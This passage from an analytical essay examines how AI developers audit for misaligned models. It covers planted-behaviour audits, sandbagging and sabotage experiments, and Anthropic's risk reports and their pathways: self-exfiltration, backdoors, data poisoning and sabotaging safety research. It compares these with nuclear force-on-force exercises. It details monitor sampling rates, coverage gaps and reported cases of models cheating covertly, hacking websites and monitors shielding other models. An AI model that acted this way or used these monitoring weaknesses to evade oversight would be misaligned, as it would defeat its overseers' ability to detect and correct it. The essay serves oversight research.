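We can compare these results with the detection error probabilities described earlier. In the first phase, the investigators missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged every benign one, for an average error rate of 75 per cent. The average was about 58 per cent in the second phase, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but if these investigators judged a model benign, an overseer would have no reason to remove deliberate underperformance from the set.

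Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each in two ways, and used two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

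With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

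At a success rate of 22.2 per cent, the agent misses about 78 per cent of planted behaviours. Even with no false alarms, its average error rate would be 39 per cent, so the behaviours would stay in the set at a cutoff of 10 per cent. The highest success rate for any combination of tool and training method was 86.6 per cent, which would bring the average below the cutoff only if the agent wrongly flagged fewer than about 7 per cent of benign models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure the false-alarm rate, but it would probably be higher than that for an agent that must always submit ten guesses.

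Investigators do much better against models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work. They gave these and two benign models to an auditor who normally assesses Anthropic's models before release. The auditor had about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated testing agent and classified all five models correctly within the allotted two hours.

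The human auditor was essential because the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to commit sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. The benign models in the game also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released model. If they had behaved as well, the scores alone would have been enough.

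Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect current Claude models overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The audit caught all three saboteurs, but this is a small sample, since a test that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The experiment also gives little reason to exclude saboteurs that conceal their aims.

The planted behaviours cover the uncertainty set unevenly and mostly leave out schemers. Sheshadri and colleagues' list includes hard-coding answers to tests, which resembles fitness-seeking, and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, which resembles an implanted motivation, but none of the 14 behaviours is a general desire for power. Taylor and colleagues' models underperformed because they were trained to, and had no further goal.

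Real misbehaviour can also be something nobody planted. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used teams to play a defined adversary. In its *force-on-force* exercises, a mock attacking force tries to reach a plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it that a real attack would damage the reactor's core or spent fuel pool. The plant's guards try to stop the attackers with simulated weapons, while a separate security force continues to protect the site.

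Before the mock attack, inspectors walk through the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a model of it. With help from members of US Special Operations Command, they then design scenarios around the weaknesses they suspect. The attackers are well informed, but their numbers, equipment and tactics stay within the *design basis threat*, the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. In this respect, they resemble a red team limited to an AI model's abilities.

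The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 lists 33 completed exercises. The defence was effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. Marginal means that the attackers disabled some of the equipment they targeted, but not enough to cause the intended damage. The results don't show how the defence would perform against an attack larger than the defined threat.

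The NRC also has an "indeterminate" category for exercises in which an anomaly distorts the outcome. For example, the guards might win by using a procedure that isn't part of the plant's protective strategy. An AI developer could use the same category when a red team fails because a tool broke or a tester misunderstood the task. Counting such a failure as a success would make the oversight look stronger than it is.

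The exercises also show why the attackers need to be evaluated. Plant operators used to assemble their own adversary teams, often including guards from the same plant, and the NRC found that the teams' abilities varied. Since October 2004 the NRC has used a force trained to common standards. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* says that special operations personnel independently evaluate this force's performance. A failed attack is then better evidence that the defence works, because evaluators have checked that the attackers are competent.

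A competent red team may not want to succeed. Wackenhut, the company that managed the new force, also provided much of the security at US nuclear plants, so it had a commercial interest in the guards performing well.

This question has become more pressing because the NRC plans to run fewer exercises itself. Its *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records a decision to give plant operators a larger role in designing scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will instead observe one exercise that the operator conducts. The decision describes the purpose of exercises as learning about weaknesses and correcting them.

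Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC's security policy, objects that operators will have too many chances to favour their own guards. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he writes that mock attackers achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998. The NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios in those tests, and the operators had strengthened their security beforehand.

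An exercise run by a plant's own operator can still reveal weaknesses. If the attackers get through, the plant has a problem no matter who organized the attack. But if they fail, an outsider has less reason to trust the result. The same is true when an AI company tests its own oversight.

### Unrealistic models, short tests and weak attacks

A model trained to misbehave may differ from one that developed the same motivation naturally, and it isn't clear which would be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their models' hidden abilities are also easier to bring out than those of a model with a goal of its own. But their models had learned directly when to underperform, without needing to reason about it, so investigators had no written plan to find.

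One reply is that an overseer needs some models with known dispositions, because otherwise it can't measure how often its tests fail. The overseer can depend less on any one kind of model by planting the same disposition in several ways and using the lowest detection rate. In *AuditBench* that would mean using a rate closer to 22 per cent than to 51 per cent. Failing to detect a model that doesn't try to hide is also informative, because a model that does try is unlikely to be easier to catch.

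Oversight looks safer than it is when the red team runs out of time, and less effective than it could be when the investigators do. Taylor and colleagues' investigators didn't get round to training one of the benign models, or to training any model on the hacking tasks. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have cleared the benign model and exposed the underperforming one they had missed.

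A deployed AI may have much more time to find flaws than any red team. If 1,000 copies run for a month, they work 720,000 hours in total. Most of those hours go to ordinary work, but an AI that can look for weaknesses as it works could search far longer than a team with a few hundred hours. An overseer can record when the team finds each flaw. If the team is still finding new ones on the last day, the overseer should expect that more remain.

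A failed attack may also reflect a lack of effort or skill. In *AuditBench*, the agent did not use one of its tools in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. On one group of models, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, but in 15 of 16 using a better tool. Anthropic warns that some models' failure rates in its workplace simulations may be low partly for a similar reason.

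An overseer can check a red team's effort by planting flaws in its own oversight. Suppose it plants 20 and the team finds 16. If a real flaw is about as hard to find as a planted one, the team has roughly a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If a second team is equally good and doesn't share the first team's blind spots, the chance that both miss it is about 4 per cent. Both figures are too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

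When the model plays the adversary, the overseer can also train it to attack. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of a test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Training on successful attacks might similarly make it harder for a schemer to hold back. But sabotage has no standard solution, unlike their tests, which had clear right answers. A model with a goal of its own might also resist the training.

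### What a report has to state

A bare statement that the red team found no way past the monitor is weak evidence about the uncertainty set, because readers can't tell which adversary the team represented. A useful report includes the team's objective, its skills and tools, what it knew about the oversight, whether it worked for the developer, and whether it stood to gain anything by succeeding.

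The report should describe the attackers' effort, including the hours spent, the number of attempts and whether they changed their approach after failures. A list of available tools isn't enough, since the team may not have used them. The report should also give the most harmful attack and the most suspicious transcripts alongside any averages, because averages hid two of Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs. Finally, it should identify who or what judged the results, since Nasr and colleagues, who checked every successful attack by hand, warn that automated graders can be unreliable.

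For models with planted motivations, the report has to include how the researchers planted each motivation, whether they trained the model to hide it, and how many benign models the investigators wrongly flagged. The overseer needs to know how often the investigators miss a planted motivation and how often they flag a benign model to decide whether to remove a motivation from the set.

Suppose ten outside experts with full documentation of a monitor spent 400 hours trying to steal data through the model's tools, and found 16 of 20 planted flaws and no others. This is reasonable evidence that a power-seeker of similar ability would struggle to steal data in that deployment. The overseer could then keep the power-seeker in the set but assume a lower chance of success. The result wouldn't justify assuming a lower chance of success for a more capable power-seeker, or for a schemer that plans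 to sabotage safety research, because the team represented neither.

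## How do developers and regulators draw the line in practice?

Anthropic has had to decide which motivations to plan for with each of its recent models, and since October 2025 it has published its reasoning in a series of risk reports. It argues that some kinds of misalignment are too unlikely to matter, and it relies on monitoring to contain others that it accepts as real. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made similar decisions about human attackers for decades.

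### Anthropic's reports up to April 2026

Anthropic had promised that once its models passed a certain capability threshold, it would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run on Claude Opus 4, done before any model had reached the threshold. It concluded that the model had a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

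Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not consider this sufficient, so it also examined specific pathways to harm one at a time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine such pathways and six months of work that drew on hundreds of people. Bowman adds that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

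Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and listed eight pathways:

1. The model underperforms on safety research across many tasks ("diffuse sandbagging").
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It leaves backdoors in code that could help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
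6. It keeps an unauthorized copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It sabotages research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It sabotages decisions in major governments.

These are kinds of harmful action, and any of several types might take them. A schemer could take all eight, and a fitness-seeker that puts effort only into work somebody will check could take the first without wanting power. The list therefore determines which harms count towards the overseer's payoff *u* in the formula for the robust value, but not which types belong in *T*.

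A second Anthropic document from the same month, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, deals with types of misalignment more directly. It separates coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue and conceal across many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, where a model pursues a dangerous goal in some situations but does nothing to advance or hide it in others.

Anthropic gave three reasons to think that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals: its training methods were unlikely to produce them, its tests had found no sign of them, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic considered the case against context-dependent misalignment "somewhat weaker" and accepted that some risk remained. For that risk, it relied on safeguards and on the claim that Opus 4.6 was too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under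 monitoring.

The first reason was based partly on experience. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, without seeing the warning signs that a coherent misaligned goal would probably produce. Anthropic noted that this argument works only if the new model resembles the earlier ones, and that poisoned training data could make it different. It also acknowledged that a model might do nothing noticeable for months because it had decided it could not risk getting caught.

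Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each of its training environments from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few where the rating failed to run. This is some evidence against the training environments being a source of power-seeking, but the grader was a Claude model, and it could only judge what each environment appeared to reward.

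### A more capable model in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave less weight to the argument from experience with earlier models, because Claude Mythos Preview differed more in capability from its predecessor than earlier releases had from theirs. The report separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the report's list, so limited access could not rule out any pathway.

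The April list had only six pathways. Anthropic left out harm at other AI developers and in governments because it had given the model to a small group of customers. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

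The April report is unusually specific about where misalignment might come from. Training might reward a bad behaviour directly, or reward a mildly bad one that generalizes into something worse. Anthropic expects both to leave traces in the training data or environments. Other sources might leave no traces. A model could keep a bad habit from *pretraining*, its initial training on large amounts of text, or generalize badly from examples that each look harmless. A deceptive model could also produce harmless-looking data on purpose.

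Anthropic kept most of these possibilities under consideration but expected leftover habits and accidental generalization to cause less severe harm, because it saw no reason for them to be strategic or consistent across contexts. The main exception it allowed was a rare harmful action that happens to arise where there is a good opportunity to do serious damage.

The February threat model included a model that makes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April one excludes "honest mistakes" by definition. A careless agent that deletes the records of a safety experiment can do as much harm as one that deletes them deliberately. Excluding careless agents is reasonable if another part of the company plans for such accidents, but it isn't evidence that the accidents are rare.

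### The August classification

The August report covers the period to 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and restores the list of eight pathways. It treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. According to the definition quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

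Anthropic then sorts misalignment in four ways:

- It is *natural* if nobody caused it on purpose, and *engineered* if a person or an AI did.
- It may lead to harm through one of the eight pathways or through some other route.
- It is *known* if there is reason to think it exists, and otherwise *unknown*.
- It is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. If the conditions are narrow enough for tests to miss, it is *context-dependent*.

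Anthropic gives separate arguments that engineered misalignment and unlisted pathways add little risk. The detailed analysis covers natural misalignment within the eight pathways. It divides this into three kinds and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
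|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

This estimates average harm, not the worst case. Pervasive misalignment still counts toward the total, but its low probability reduces its contribution.

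The missing rating for harm therefore matters. To take invented numbers, suppose that known misalignment is certain to exist and would do 1 unit of harm without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent 90 per cent of it. Its expected harm is then 0.1 units. Suppose also that pervasive misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing and that 30 per cent of its harm would get past the safeguards. Its expected harm is greater than that of known misalignment if it would do more than about 33 units of harm without safeguards. Severe misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe, so a factor of 33 is plausible.

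### Claims that exclude a type and claims that contain it

Claims 3 and 8 come closest to removing types from the set. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic argues that it would have noticed such misalignment in earlier models, that the misaligned models it trained on purpose were not subtle, and that a model is unlikely to start misbehaving in deployment without showing any sign of it in training. It also trusts its tests to remain informative when models suspect they are being evaluated.

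Claim 8 does the same for implanted motivations. Anthropic argues that an attacker would struggle to insert a capable backdoor undetected and would have little reason to want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects to the second step because an attacker may want the flaw but not its worst consequences. For example, someone who planted a motivation to steal trade secrets might produce a model that does much more than steal them.

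In Claim 2, Anthropic acknowledges that its models have misbehaved, but regards the behaviour as an excessive drive to finish the task and expects little catastrophic harm from it. In Claim 5, it adds that its safeguards will probably stop known and context-dependent misalignment before it causes a catastrophe. Claim 6 is a weaker version of Claim 5 that covers pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects it, arguing that misalignment that has gone unnoticed is unlikely to have been mitigated.

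Claim 4 combines both approaches. It relies on the arguments of Claim 3, but with less confidence, because tests can more easily miss behaviour that appears only in a few contexts. It also relies on the arguments that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models are not capable enough. The analysis still includes this type but treats its abilities as limited, much as Google DeepMind's inability argument does.

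A schemer is hard to classify as pervasively or context-dependently misaligned. Its goal is always present, which suggests pervasive misalignment. But under the August definition, pervasive misalignment is expected to show up in training or tests, where a schemer takes care to behave well. Mowshowitz points out that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and thinks it could be more dangerous.

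In an experiment he describes from the same report, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward on the current episode. The trained model cheated more where it could identify a grader or a reward, and often tried to hide its cheating when told that somebody would check. Elsewhere it still looked fairly well aligned. On an impossible coding task, it cheated significantly less when the prompt presented the task as a test for cheating. The same prompt change had made little difference before this training. A developer that relied on the openly labelled test would therefore underestimate how often the trained model cheats.

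### Monitoring and repeated attempts

The main argument for Claim 5 is that a model would have to try several times to cause a catastrophe. Some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and Anthropic would notice at least one and prevent the rest. The argument resembles the shutdown rule in the audit example, and it depends on where the attempts take place.

According to Mowshowitz, one automated monitor reads all the output that most internal users generate through the most common agent software. A second reads both prompts and outputs for a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in common coding tools. For other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, the sampling rate is 0.2 per cent. A further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

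Suppose that a monitor recognizes 80 per cent of the harmful actions it reads, the *d* of the audit example. If it reads all the traffic, it has an 80 per cent chance of catching a single attempt. If it reads 0.2 per cent of the traffic, it has only about a 1.6 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, and the model would have to make nearly 1,900 attempts for that chance to reach 95 per cent. The assumed 80 per cent may also be too high for the whole system, because the filtering stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases removed most of the true alarms.

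Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these. A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Both checks are useful, though a scheming model would have reason to withhold its best guesses when asked.

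Some harms can result from a single successful attempt. If a model copies itself to a computer outside the company, detecting the transfer afterwards may not undo it. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and contain such a copy. Mowshowitz finds this part of the argument unconvincing and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be harmless.

### Why so much depends on covert capability

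Claim 1 is that current models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to act against oversight without leaving evidence that the overseer would notice. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, keeping incriminating content out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

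Claim 1, that models can't misbehave secretly, doesn't appear in the table above, but it supports most of the ratings there. If it is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that no saboteur exists, which supports Claims 3 and 4. Monitoring should also catch any saboteur that does exist, which supports Claims 5 and 6. If Claim 1 is false, a successful schemer would also produce a clean record, and the monitors would miss many of its actions. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would then fail.

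Suppose, for illustration, that if Claim 1 is true, pervasive misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing and 30 per cent of its harm would get past the safeguards. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 10 and 90 per cent. The expected harm is then 30 times as high if Claim 1 is false. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, it accounts for about 77 per cent of the total expected harm.

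The two figures rise together because one failure affects both, just as one hostile model could misuse all ten channels. Averaging each figure separately and then multiplying the averages would underestimate the total by about 40 per cent. The August formula is arithmetically correct, but its factors are not independent pieces of evidence.

METR has pointed out that misaligned reasoning need not be explicit. A model might favour one conclusion in a safety experiment without writing, or even forming, anything resembling a plan to sabotage the experiment. Anthropic's definition covers this case because it includes computations that nobody can observe, but a monitor that searches written reasoning for bad intentions would find nothing. The August report discloses that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks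 acceptable.

Claim 1 can also be true of a model but give little protection if the company doesn't look at the evidence of misbehaviour it collects.

### From "very low" to "low"

In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites during tests that gave them unintended internet access. Mowshowitz stresses that the company hadn't noticed the incidents at the time and looked for them only after similar events at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic would notice something worse.

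In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had increased. The company had become less sure of the evidence it had used to rule out types of motivation, rather than identifying a new type to add to the set. In particular, the Hugging Face attack made it less confident that misalignment of this scale would arise only in models trained to have it.

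Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run had the same chance of such an incident, a test of 300 runs would miss the behaviour more than 99 per cent of the time. The chance probably varies between runs, since a model can break into a website only when a test gives it access to one. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three were the only incidents, or which time period, models and kinds of evaluation the review covered.

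It is hard to tell how large a change the new rating represents. Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, the technical document released with a model. On 25 June it corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Readers couldn't have detected the error from the labels alone, because neither has a stated probability range. In the audit example, planning for the power-seeker becomes worthwhile once its probability exceeds about 4 per cent, and an overseer who knows only that the risk is "low" can't tell whether it does.

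The higher rating also follows from Anthropic's subtotals. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

### Unlisted pathways and outside reviews

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient. The main support for this is that Anthropic looked carefully for others and found none it considered important. A careful search is some evidence, especially if people with different expertise took part. But the same company made the list and ran the search, so an idea its staff overlooked would be missing from both.

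Mowshowitz compares the list to a test set. If developers prepare defences against eight dangers they have thought of, success against those eight is weak evidence that the defences will work against a ninth, unless they were built without knowledge of what the test would contain. His example is the events at OpenAI. Most of the harm there, including damage to the training process, was incidental, and no model had to intend to sabotage safety research to have a similar effect.

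Anthropic's partial reply is that it treats the pathways as representative of the risks it means to cover, so a defence against them may also work against related routes. General safeguards, such as limits on access, also don't depend on a complete list of pathways. This reply is stronger for monitoring that looks for any unexplained behaviour than for monitoring that looks for signs of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz recommends that the monitors also flag anything they cannot understand and that no part of the system be completely exempt from checks.

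An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot with access to unpublished evidence. According to Bowman and colleagues, both endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and said the process had led Anthropic to change its training to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

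METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which rated the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that Anthropic does not adequately support this rating. The finding concerns a threat other than misalignment and doesn't establish that the rating was wrong. But it shows that an informed reader can accept one of Anthropic's low ratings and find the argument for another inadequate. A reader who saw only the summary table could not make that distinction.

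In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommended that analysts look instead for ways it could be unsafe. Anthropic chose the title "risk report" partly to avoid claiming that it had reached a predetermined level of safety. But each numbered claim is still that something is unlikely, low or mitigated, so the risk of confirmation bias remains. Assigning a separate team to refute Claim 1 would address Leveson's objection more directly.

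### The nuclear design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rather than the plant's operator, decides which attackers a nuclear plant must prepare for. It defines them in a design basis threat, which mock attackers represent in force-on-force exercises. Its regulations describe the attackers in general terms, as well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and able to operate in one or more teams. They may have help from an insider and may use vehicle bombs or cyber attacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

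The design basis threat works much like an uncertainty set, since a plant's duty to defend against an attack is no weaker when the NRC considers that attack possible but improbable. In this respect, the nuclear rule is closer to worst-case oversight than Anthropic's reports are, because they weigh each kind of misalignment by its probability.

Reactor operators are not responsible for defending against some threats. Since 1967, US regulations have not required them to protect reactors against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The question arose when opponents of a plant in Florida feared that Cuba might attack it. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it also declined to make operators responsible for stopping deliberate attacks by large aircraft, and relied on the federal government for that protection.

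The government has made a private guard force responsible for attacks up to a certain size and the state responsible for larger ones, without claiming that the larger ones will never happen. This division resembles the tiers an overseer might use when no single rule can cover every type, except that a different party defends against the extreme tier.

The nuclear industry has had some influence on where the NRC draws its line. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had strengthened the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The GAO found the process generally logical, and the new threat included more attackers and larger vehicle bombs. But the industry had objected to certain weapons in the draft, and the NRC's threat staff then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials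 attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence.

The GAO found that the process made it appear that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself. It did not establish that the officials were wrong. It recommended that an office other than the one assessing the threat collect the industry's views, and that the commissioners have explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle.

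This is the danger of shrinking a set until some rule fits it. A regulator can avoid this danger and still consider feasibility if one group first describes the threat from evidence about attackers and another then decides how much of it the operator must handle. Reviewers can then see what the second group removed.

### Where the comparison fails

Anthropic itself defines misalignment, lists the pathways, assesses the evidence and chooses the rating, and it has a commercial interest in using the model. The GAO could compare the NRC staff's original recommendations with the final threat. An outsider could do the same for Anthropic only if the company kept its first list of types and pathways, recorded the reason for each later removal, and gave the outsider access to these records.

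In a step towards outside control, Anthropic has since April 2026 allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report. He expects that a developer whose model technically crosses a risk threshold, but seems harmless, would change the threshold or find another way around it. By contrast, a nuclear operator that disliked the design basis threat would have to persuade the NRC to change it.

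The adversary is also the developer's own product. Anthropic can retrain a model, study its internal workings, or decide not to build a more capable one, whereas the NRC cannot make terrorists less hostile or inspect their intentions. But the developer also has a conflict of interest that plant operators don't, because assuming a stronger adversary means admitting that a model it made and wants to use could be more dangerous.

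An insider at a nuclear plant is the closest equivalent to a misaligned model, since both already have legitimate access. A plant can require two employees to be present for sensitive work, on the assumption that two people are unlikely to be traitors for the same reason. But Anthropic's monitors are Claude models, which share much of their training with the models they watch. A monitor could therefore protect the model it watches, as the judges did when they gave false labels to protect another model's refusals.

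When the NRC decides that an attack is too large for a nuclear plant's guards, the military and the police still have the job of preventing it. If an AI developer leaves a type out of its set because it seems too unlikely or too hard to defend against, no public body has a comparable duty to contain it. The people affected by the AI then bear the risk, usually without knowing it.
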